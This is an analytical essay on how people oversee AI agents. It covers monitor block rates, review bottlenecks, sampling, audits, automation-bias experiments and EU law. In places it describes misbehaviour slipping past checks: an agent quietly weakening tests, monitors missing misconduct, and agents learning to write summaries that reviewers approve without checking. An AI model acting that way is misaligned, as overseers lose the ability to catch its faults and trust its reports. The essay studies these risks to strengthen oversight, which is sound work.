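The base-rate arithmetic also applies to AI output, because it does not depend on whether a person or a machine made the items. The engineer from earlier has agents that propose 200 changes a day. If one change in a thousand contains a serious hidden fault, that is one bad change every five working days. With the classifier from the first example, the engineer would get about two flags a week, half of them false alarms, which is manageable. If the false positive rate were 5%, there would be about 50 false alarms for every real fault. Whether 49% precision is manageable therefore depends on how many flags there are, how long each takes to investigate, and whether the engineer still takes them seriously after the fortieth false alarm.

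The comparison with AI is weaker on the capability of those being overseen. Most people who post online may know more than the moderators about their own slang or politics, but they are rarely more capable than the whole system, which can compare their behaviour with that of billions of other accounts. Some opponents are more skilled. Meta describes an Iranian influence operation in which some accounts posed as political scientists while others spread their messages. A reviewer looking at one such post might find nothing wrong with it, because the deception was in the relationship between the accounts. Meta caught the network before it had built a real audience, so a platform can sometimes beat a skilled opponent by looking at patterns across accounts, which is encouraging for oversight of AI agents that leave detailed records. But Meta had better information than its opponents, and this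 precedent doesn't show what happens when the overseen system is more capable than everything checking it.

Another difference is how much lasting harm a wrong decision can do. A platform can restore a video, and although the delay may hurt, most wrong removals do no permanent damage, so platforms can let software act first and hear appeals later. Missed violations are harder to undo even on social media, since a victim may never recover money lost to a scam. An AI agent with access to a payment system can leak card numbers or delete records in seconds, and the damage may be irreversible. Actions like these have to be checked before they are carried out, and the tolerable rate of missed problems is much lower.

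Platforms also learn about moderation mistakes from appeals and user reports, which AI oversight would struggle to copy. The owner of a removed post knows about the removal, usually cares about it and will complain without being paid to. Users who see a bad post can report it. When an automated reviewer approves a change with a subtle bug, nobody is in a position to report the mistake, at least until the bug causes trouble. If the reviewer wrongly blocks a change, the agent can object, but it might object just as readily when the block was right.

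The most important difference between moderating content and overseeing AI systems is whether people can judge an item once they look at it. Despite disagreements over satire and hate speech, a moderator who speaks the language can usually decide whether a sampled post breaks the rules. The rest of the platforms' system depends on this ability, because human labels train the classifiers, audits of random samples measure their precision, and prevalence estimates show roughly how much they miss. Where people can judge sampled work from AI agents equally well, the precedent supports using automated checks to cover the volume and people to audit those checks.

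The precedent gives much less support for overseeing work that the auditors do not understand. If none of them can tell whether the new encryption routine from the earlier example is safe, reviewing ten thousand similar routines would not help. They could still publish a precision of 97.6%, but it would mean only that they agreed with the classifier 97.6% of the time.

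## How much of the work of AI agents do people still check?

In August 2026, monitoring software at the AI company Anthropic flagged about 100,000 records of work by the company's agents each week and passed about 50 of them to a person. Anthropic uses its Claude models for much of its research and programming, so these figures are an early look at supervision in a workplace where agents produce most of the code.

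### What reaches a person at Anthropic

Anthropic released the figures in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes two kinds of monitor. One examines an action before the agent carries it out, and can block or change it. Agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and this monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or roughly 21,000 that month. The other monitor reads transcripts of what agents have already done. Of the transcripts it flags, it sends people only the highest-priority ones, about one in 2,000.

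*Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (박정환, 2026) reports that monitors covered 100% of agent actions and that about 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's busiest internal platform alone. People could not have done this monitoring, since reviewing each of a billion decisions for ten seconds would take about 11,000 eight-hour shifts a day.

A block rate of 0.002% sounds reassuring, but it could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most of what they do wrong. If *b* is the share of actions that the monitor ought to block, *r* is its recall and *f* is its false positive rate, then:

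block rate = *br* + (1 − *b*)*f*

The false positive rate therefore can't be much above 0.002%. The share of dangerous actions the monitor catches can't exceed the block rate divided by *b*, the share of all actions that are dangerous, but nobody outside the company knows *b*. If one action in a million is dangerous, the monitor could be catching all of them, in which case about 95% of its blocks would be false alarms. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, it catches at most a fifth. 박정환 says that to tell these cases apart, outsiders would need the monitor's detection rate on known misbehaviour and independent testers who try to get past it. Anthropic says it will embed outside evaluators with about as much access as its internal risk teams have.

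Employees also supervise the agents they start themselves, so people see more agent work than the 50 transcripts. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August these interactive agents were working six hours for every hour their users worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the work week to read everything their agents wrote. The researchers call human attention the bottleneck, and describe employees building tools to keep track of what their agents are doing.

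Fortin (2026) reports in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* that interactive agent sessions sat idle for about 80% of their duration, waiting for somebody to answer. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, gives the 80% as a share of delays rather than of total time, which is a weaker claim. According to Fortin, one engineer likened the agents to small children, who make as much fuss over an unopened drink as over a bleeding finger. An employee supervising agents this way has to work out which requests matter before checking any of them.

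### From checking steps to checking results

People have kept more control over what agents work on than over how they do it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, reports that in a typical session the person made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the execution decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of work at the company, where researchers still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system.

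Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. No part of the work was fully autonomous. Bodkin and colleagues point out that "leads" means the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves, and that a person can do all of this without understanding the work. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

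Checking only the results is a reasonable way to save time, and managers have always done it. It catches an experiment that comes out implausibly well, but is much less likely to catch a bug that shifts the result by a few percent in the expected direction.

### When work arrives faster than people can review it

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged as of May. The company warned that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But quantity is the relevant measure for reviewers, who have to read code before they can tell whether it is useful. Neely (2026), in *When agents scale, human-sized systems break first (Anthropic)*, reports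 that changes merged across the company rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September.

Anthropic predicted in June that human review would "become the bottleneck to AI development" if people could not review code as quickly as Claude writes it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human review as already having become the bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge, but this does not add any human review.

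The arithmetic of the bottleneck is simple. Let *λ* be the number of changes that arrive each day and *μ* the number that people can review. If *λ* is larger than *μ*, a team can merge the excess without review, and then:

coverage = *μ* / *λ*

Or it can make every change wait its turn, and then:

backlog after *t* days = (*λ* − *μ*) × *t*

The payment-system engineer from earlier can read 20 of the 200 changes that arrive each day, so coverage is 10%. If the engineer insists on reading everything, the backlog grows by 180 changes a day. After a five-day week it contains 900 changes, which would take another 45 working days to read even if the agents stopped.

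Delays become a problem before the queue starts growing without limit. In the simplest standard model of a queue, where changes arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, the average time from arrival to decision is 1 / (*μ* − *λ*). For a reviewer who can handle 20 changes a day (*μ*), that is a tenth of a day when an average of 10 arrive daily (*λ*), one day at 19, and ten days at 19.9. A team that wants quick answers therefore has to keep its reviewers' workload well below capacity, which is hard to justify to a manager who sees idle agents.

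Suppose review used to take 20% of an engineer's week, and output per engineer rises eightfold. Reviewing everything at the old speed would take 8 × 20% = 160% of the week. An engineer who did nothing but review could cover 62.5% of the code, and one who still spent only a fifth of the week on it could cover 12.5%. If review used to take a share *s* of the week and everything must still be reviewed at the old speed, output can grow at most 1/*s* times, or fivefold here, even if writing code becomes instant. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that The Next Web also mentions. Under this law, the part of a process that does not speed up limits the gain from speeding up the rest.

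The 20% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If review took only 5% of the week, an eightfold rise would bring it to 40%, which is unpleasant but possible. Reviewers may also read faster with better tools, or find that much of the new code is repetitive. But twelve times as many merged changes in four months would be hard to handle just by reading faster, and a company can't train reviewers who know its systems nearly that fast.

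### What happened to code review in open-source projects

Public software projects offer direct evidence on human review, because anyone can see who reviewed what. Bodkin and colleagues examined code from 224 organisations working on AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with three quarters from late 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter contained between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests. They counted a pull request as reviewed if at least one person other than its author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks of submission.

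The review rate for pull requests with no detected AI use stayed at its early 2024 level of about 80%. The rate for those with detected AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight, regardless of how many pull requests they submitted.

An invented example shows how this can happen. One person submits 100 AI-written changes, and colleagues review 60 of them. Nine others submit ten each, and colleagues review eight of every ten. The review rate is 69% if every change counts equally (the unweighted figure) and 78% if every person does (the weighted figure). The gap in the study therefore probably comes from a few prolific contributors, rather than from reviewers being more relaxed about AI-written code in general. The weighted figure is the better guide to how reviewers treat AI code. The unweighted figure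 matters more to somebody worried about unreviewed code, because the prolific contributor's 40 unreviewed changes are in the software either way.

Human review dropped most among accounts that submit in bulk. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 "fleet operators", accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in any one quarter. People reviewed fewer than 30% of these accounts' changes, down from about 50% in early 2024. Among repositories that were active throughout, the rate fell less, to about 40%. The researchers defined fleet operators by volume, regardless of signs of AI use, and the group's review rate was already low before agents became common. Some of these accounts may be submitting routine updates that hardly need a reviewer. Still, the drop is what we would expect if people stop reviewing individual changes once one source produces too many.

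Human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code also fell, to 46% of the early 2024 rate for changes without detected AI use and to 36% for changes with it. Bodkin and colleagues read this as a sign of declining attention, but attention may have stayed about the same while the amount of code grew. The median regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024, which implies about 1.3 times as many comments per contributor (2.8 × 0.46). For contributors with signs of AI use, the figure is about 1.1 (3.0 × 0.36). The calculation is rough because these figures describe slightly different groups, but it suggests that reviewers were writing at least as many comments as before and spreading them over about three times as much code. Cleaner code or automated reviewers that catch the obvious problems first could also reduce human comments, and the study can't rule out either.

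The study is good evidence that human attention per line has fallen, but weak evidence that people have stopped reviewing AI-written code. A formal review can be a careful reading or a single click, and a count of reviews doesn't measure how many faults the reviewers missed. The researchers found traces of AI use in only 17% of pull requests by the end of the study period, which they treat as a minimum. The group without detected AI use must contain some AI-written code, which would hide part of any real difference between the groups. Open-source projects also don't show what happens inside Anthropic or OpenAI, where agents write far more of the code and the public can't see the reviews.

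### How far a random sample goes

If people can't read everything, they can read a random sample. Suppose a share *r* of all changes contains a certain kind of fault. The chance that *n* randomly chosen changes include none of them is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *r*) ≈ 3 / *r*

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small *r*, ln(1 − *r*) is about −*r*. For the engineer who can read 20 changes a day:

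| Share of changes with the fault | Sample for a 95% chance of including one | Reading time for one engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 30 | 1.5 days |
| 1% | about 300 | 15 days |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 150 days |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | 1,500 days |

The formula does not include the total number of changes, so a sample of 300 is enough for a fault present in 1% of changes whether the agents produced 10,000 changes or 10 million. Sampling is therefore the one kind of human review that does not have to grow with output. The sample size needed depends on how rare the fault is. The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every instance of the fault in the sample. A reviewer who spots only half of them needs twice the sample.

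For comparison, a random sample of 50 transcripts a week would have a 95% chance of including a problem only if the problem affected at least about 6% of Anthropic's transcripts. Over a year, the 2,600 sampled transcripts would have the same chance of including a problem that affected about one in 870. The 50 that people actually read each week are the ones the monitor ranked as most worrying, so they are much more likely to contain something bad than a random 50. But reading them can't uncover misbehaviour that the monitor doesn't recognise. Reading even a small random sample of unflagged transcripts would help with that, which is why content platforms sample posts their classifiers left up.

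Sampling is much better at finding repeated problems than single ones. If people read a random 10% of changes, an agent that weakens a test once has a 90% chance of escaping notice. If it does so 29 times, the chance that reviewers see at least one case is about 95%, and someone can then search for the rest and correct the agent. Sampling therefore works well for sloppy coding but poorly for leaked card numbers, because a single leak is enough to cause serious harm.

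### Testing the people instead of the code

Bodkin and colleagues propose a different use of sampling, which they call a comprehension audit. Independent experts choose a piece of research or engineering and question the people responsible for it, as examiners question a doctoral student. Each audit covers a "contribution", such as a new training method, which may include many pull requests. The auditors first study the code and documents. Then, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, staff have to explain the design, how it can fail and why they made the main decisions, without using AI to produce the answers.

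At least one person on the team must be able to answer for each important aspect. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since no one in the field can do that reliably. If the team fails, the company pauses the release of anything that depends on the contribution until the team fixes the gap. A team that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything.

The formula above, now set to 99% confidence, gives the number of audits needed. If staff don't understand a quarter of contributions, 17 random audits are enough to find at least one failure with that confidence. If they don't understand 5%, it takes 90. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a trial of 22 audits over three months, which would take two full-time auditors about 1,000 hours in total (about 45 per audit) and the company's staff about 150. That is a small expense for a company that spends billions on computing.

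Auditing this way handles large volumes of code better than reading a sample does. If an agent writes ten times as much code for the same contribution, auditors need longer to prepare, but they don't need to do ten times as many audits. Staff who know they may have to explain their work at short notice also have a reason to keep up with it, including the parts that nobody audits.

The weakness is that an audit tests understanding and does not search for faults. A team could explain its encryption service well and still have missed one bad line among 50,000. Engineers who learned the design from an agent's summary could also answer fluently while repeating the summary's errors. The auditors are supposed to form their own view, but the proposal lets them use AI to prepare too, and they would be under the same time pressure as everyone else.

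No frontier AI company has tried the idea yet. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that a trial that found no gaps could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audits were too easy. They also expect that some staff might cram beforehand, that companies might pressure auditors they pay, and that there are few qualified auditors to hire. Giving short notice and having outsiders appoint the auditors would help with the cramming and the pressure. A trial still seems well worth running, because the figures that companies now publish measure how much the agents do and how often software intervenes, not whether anyone understands the result.

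### Slowing production to the speed of review

The other reply is to let agents produce only as much as people can check. In the simplest version, a team limits the number of changes waiting for review, and once the limit is reached, an agent can't start a new change until a reviewer has finished with an old one. The backlog then can't grow past the limit, and every change gets reviewed. Interactive sessions already work a little like this, because an agent that stops to ask a question produces nothing until somebody answers.

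If review takes 20% of the time, output can rise up to fivefold with full review still in place. A team can also require full review only for sensitive changes. If only 15 of the 200 daily changes touch payments or customer data, the engineer can read all 15 and leave the rest to automated review and sampling. But somebody has to decide which changes are sensitive. Leaving that to the agents would bring back the problem with Amodei and colleagues' robot, which asked permission only when it judged an action to be risky.

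Idle agents are expensive, and competitors may not wait while a company reviews its agents' work. Frontier AI developers face the same difficulty on a larger scale when they consider slowing down. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) connects Anthropic's new measurements to a call by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, for leading developers to slow down together. The Next Web reports Anthropic's view that if one company paused alone, it would mostly change who is in the lead. That is a fair argument about pausing frontier development, since rivals would use the time to catch up. It is a much weaker excuse for a company not to review changes to its own payment system, because the company suffers much of the harm from its own outages and leaks.

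A limit based on approvals also pressures the reviewer to approve work without reading it. When every agent is waiting for one engineer, the engineer can get them working again fastest by approving everything. The dashboard would show full coverage and no backlog even if the engineer had stopped reading. A team that ties production to review therefore needs a separate check on the reviews, such as comprehension audits or a second review of a random sample.

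## Do people catch the errors in the AI work they review?

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that better automation leaves human operators less prepared to step in. Operators who rarely have to act get out of practice and lose track of what the system is doing. They then have to take over in the situations the automation couldn't handle. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the same thing is now happening to people who supervise AI agents.

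The engineer who approves changes to the payment system wrote much of that code before AI agents arrived. Now the engineer mostly reads and approves changes. Nearly all of them are fine, but a serious fault turns up once every few weeks. The engineer might miss it because they trust the agent, their attention has drifted, they are tired by the sixtieth approval of the day, or they no longer know the code well enough to recognise the fault. Researchers have tested some of these explanations much better than others.

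### Trusting a system that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested for it by giving 192 people four hard questions each, with two possible answers per question, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave an answer and their confidence in it, then questioned an OpenAI chat model and answered again, spending about seven minutes per question. They knew the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had collected the model's own answers beforehand, and these were right for exactly three of each person's four questions.

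Participants got 55% right on their own and 71% after talking to the model. The model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by always copying its answer.

The model was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and participants got 72 of those (38%) right. They scored 71% overall, four points below the model, so they must have rejected about 100 (18%) of its 576 correct answers. The 38% overstates how often participants caught errors themselves, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation.

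If *b* is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, the effect of this kind of review on accuracy is:

change in accuracy = 0.38*b* − 0.18(1 − *b*)

Review improves accuracy overall only if the model is wrong about a third of the time or more. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, reviewers would correct about two answers in every hundred and change 17 correct answers to wrong ones. People would probably overrule a more accurate model less often, which would reduce the damage, but they would probably also catch fewer of its errors. Wrongly rejecting good work does less harm in code review, since sending back a good change wastes time without necessarily breaking anything.

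In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. Participants read an AI model's answer and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Ten people who researched the questions with no AI help also averaged 73%.

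Researching the AI's answer made participants more confident in it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of the answer. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Suppose an answer makes six claims and one is false. Someone who looks up three at random has an even chance of missing the false one, and will then feel they have checked the answer.

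These results make the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues look less encouraging. In that experiment, people with an AI assistant did better than both the assistant and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants did worse on the exam questions when they talked to the assistant for more than one turn. Perhaps people answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answer to the rest. This strategy is sensible, but it only works while people know things the model doesn't.

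### Approving the same request again and again

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The best measurement comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The 1,053 paid testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

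This is also the closest available test of whether attention falls when faults are rare, since each tester saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. But it can't separate the effect of rarity from the effect of repetition, because by the fifty-first request a tester had both clicked "approve" many times and seen nothing go wrong. To separate them, researchers would need to vary the share of dangerous commands while keeping the number of requests the same.

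The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone whose files a bad command could delete. Anthropic also ran the study to support its decision to replace most permission requests with an automated classifier called auto mode. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so combining the two would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The comparison doesn't include false alarms, and a classifier can always catch more by blocking more, but that doesn't easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points between the classifier and the testers.

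Users' behaviour outside the experiment is harder to interpret. They approve 97% of permission requests, which would be reasonable if 97% of the commands were harmless. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off, which is more worrying. When Claude presents a plan, however, users reject it 39% of the time. They often do so because they want something different, not because they spotted a danger, but the rate does suggest that people engage more with a few substantial decisions than with many small ones. Mitchell and colleagues recommend similar designs, in which an agent finishes a logical unit of work and the user then reviews all of its changes together.

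### Learning less by letting the AI do the work

Even an attentive reviewer can't catch a fault they don't understand. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI help stops people from acquiring the knowledge they would need. They recruited 52 developers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio, and a random half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding bugs, reading code and understanding the library's main ideas.

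The group with AI scored lower by 4.15 points out of 27, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.01). That is about 15% of the total, although Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17%, and Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The largest gap was on the debugging questions, which is a problem for oversight because reviewers have to find faults. Developers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which probably taught them how the library fails. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

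Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it:

| Use of the AI assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
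| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the developers who asked about concepts may already have been better at learning. But the pattern fits larger trials. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one with about a thousand high-school students, in which a basic GPT-4 tutor raised scores on maths practice by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam taken without AI by 17%. In another, 968 people practised empathic communication themselves while the AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by nearly one standard deviation, a large effect. Reviewing an agent's work is more like the first trial, because the AI does the task and the person gives the feedback.

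All of these trials measure how well people learn something new. Bainbridge's argument is about experts who lose skills they already have, and the evidence for that is weaker. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), an analysis of competitive programmers, finds a shift in how different cohorts practise that is consistent with AI use, but its tests can't show that AI caused the shift. Some developers feel that they are gaining skills. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026), a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, 36.9% described doing work that had been beyond their reach. This is compatible with the quiz results, because people can produce more with AI and still understand less of what they produce.

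### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", which goes further than any of these experiments supports. They review other people's studies and report no new measurements. In their account, agents produce more material than users can follow and keep interrupting them for approval. Tired users then fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct if it passes the tests. They also get less practice at the work itself, which makes them more dependent on the shortcuts. Developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, so the agents learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that users approve even faster.

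The early steps have decent support. Researchers have observed experienced developers using both of these shortcuts, and refusals in Anthropic's experiment fell as sessions went on. The evidence for lasting harm is weaker and includes users' own reports and a preliminary finding of lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. A good test would follow the same reviewers for a year and compare how many planted errors they caught at the beginning and the end. Mitchell and colleagues call the training loop "potential" and don't show that it has affected a deployed agent. Wen and colleagues' experiment does make it plausible that training on reviewers' shortcuts would have this effect.

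One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This difference makes adaptation harder but doesn't rule it out.

Their proposed remedies don't depend on the strongest version of the argument. One is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. Participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments did this and still deferred to the AI, so it is probably not enough when reviewers know little about the subject. Regular work without AI should help them build that knowledge, and the results on learning offer some support for this.

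Another method is to plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the reviewer catches. This directly measures recall, which is otherwise very hard to measure. If the payment-system engineer catches 12 of 20 planted faults, the estimate is 60%, although with so few faults the true rate could be from about 40% to 80%. The planted faults have to resemble real ones, or the engineer will learn to recognise the planted ones. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results.

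### Experienced users interrupt more often

The best evidence that people do adapt comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which tracked how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. On its own, that looks like growing complacency. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is the stretch of work between one user message and the next.)

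Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users now supervise by letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step. This may well be better supervision, given how little the testers caught by approving commands one at a time. It would also free up attention for the decisions that matter.

But some of the increase in interruptions probably comes from the change in settings. A user who approves every command can stop a bad one by refusing it, while a user who has switched approvals off has to interrupt. Some interruptions also don't catch a mistake. In Anthropic's sample, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help to continue alone. The people who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, since those who had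 bad experiences may have given up much earlier. The study didn't measure how many of the agent's errors new or experienced users missed.

The same study found less human supervision on harder tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

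Knowledge of the subject seems to help more clearly than time spent with the tool. In the study of 400,000 coding sessions described earlier, Anthropic separately examined those that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests. Experts still reached a verified success in 15% of these sessions, and novices in 4%. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19%, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Claude rated both expertise and outcomes from the transcripts, so the exact figures may be off. If they are roughly right, good supervision depends on the kind of understanding that Shen and Tamkin's participants failed to acquire when they handed the coding to AI.

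### Would people check more if they had more at stake?

Recchia and colleagues tested whether payment, a rough substitute for having to answer for mistakes, makes reviewers check more carefully, and the results are not very encouraging.

In their first experiment, half of the participants knew about a possible £6 bonus, which had no significant effect on their accuracy. But the bonus was small and indirect, because it depended on whether an AI model improved by imitating the participant's way of questioning. The second experiment gave a later wave of participants a much better incentive of $15 for each correct answer, on top of $17.50 for every question they completed. Accuracy among those who didn't receive the AI's list of points to check was 74% both with and without the bonus. Among those who did, it was 72% without the bonus and 75% with it. The money may have encouraged better research,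 but the researchers had also changed the instructions, and the later wave had only 39 people. Participants with the bonus still became more confident in wrong answers.

A little evidence suggests that higher stakes make people check more, but none here shows that they make people much better at finding errors they don't know how to recognise. Accountability might work better for the permission requests, where the commands were clearly dangerous and a tester mainly had to read them. But it could backfire if the company holds the engineer responsible for delays as well as faults. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest removing targets that reward high output and giving the review to someone who doesn't benefit from approval.

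### What European law requires of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, education and access to essential services. An agent that only writes ordinary business software may well fall outside this category.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, its overseers must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. The article names automation bias and requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it.

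An organisation using a system that identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but that July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed fields and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. It also softens a separate duty to train staff. Companies originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about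 AI, and now only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

Providers can clearly meet some of Article 14's requirements, such as building a stop button and letting a person overrule the system. They can also warn overseers about automation bias, but Recchia and colleagues' participants missed most of the AI's errors even though they had been told it was sometimes wrong. A provider can't stop an employer from giving one overseer 500 decisions a day, and Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias.

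Requiring two reviewers can still leave most errors uncaught. If each caught 13.6% of errors, the rate for the testers who saw the dangerous command, and their misses were independent, together they would catch about 25%, or fewer if they overlooked the same things. Trained examiners comparing faces may do far better than testers clicking through commands, but that would need to be measured.

The experiments therefore give little reason to assume that an overseer who has everything on Article 14's list will catch most errors. But none of them tested trained specialists with a manageable workload and good tools, so they don't rule out effective oversight. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, so a company could comply without knowing how many errors its overseers miss. The overdue technical standards could require companies to measure this. For instance, an employer that uses AI to rank job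 applicants could add a few applications with deliberately wrong scores each month and report how many its overseers corrected.

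## When is checking an answer easier than producing it?

People miss many errors when they review AI work unaided, but some answers are easy to check no matter how hard they were to find. For example, a person looking for two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 can try one prime after another, and will succeed on the 23rd. Anyone who already has the answer, 83 and 97, can confirm it with one multiplication.

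Finding the prime factors of a large number is harder than checking them, and the difference grows with the size of the number. An ordinary computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody knows an efficient way for it to recover them from the product. A reviewer can check an AI's factors by multiplying them, without trusting the AI or understanding its method. This difference is the main reason to hope that a weak overseer can check a stronger system, so it matters how much other work is also easier to check than to produce.

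### Answers that come with a proof

Computer scientists measure a question's difficulty by how fast the number of steps needed to answer it grows with the question's length. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the steps grow no faster than some fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube. Polynomial time is a rough standard for what is feasible. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. The class NP contains those where every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90?" is in NP, because the factor is the proof. Most computer scientists believe that some NP questions are outside P, so that finding an answer can be much harder than checking it, but nobody has proved this.

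In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) compare the complexity classes P and NP to two ways of training AI. Learning from human demonstrations corresponds to P, because the system learns to do what people can do themselves. Learning from human ratings corresponds to NP, because the system can also learn to do things that people can recognise but not do, such as a simulated robot's backflip.

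For a problem in NP, only a "yes" answer is guaranteed to have a short proof. If the question is whether the agents' new payment code has a bug, one input that crashes the code proves that it does. But the overseer usually wants to confirm that the code has no bug, and there may be no short proof of that even if it's true.

### Questioning a more powerful prover

A limited checker can check more claims if it can ask questions. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a prover that has far more and may be lying. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true claim. If the claim is false, the verifier must reject it with high probability, whatever the prover answers.

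Suppose a colour-blind verifier holds a red ball and a green ball, which look identical to the verifier, and a prover claims that the colours differ. The verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they changed places. A prover who sees two colours always answers correctly. If the balls are the same colour, the prover can only guess, and has about one chance in a million of getting 20 rounds right. After 20 correct answers, the verifier can therefore be confident that the colours differ, despite being unable to see the difference.

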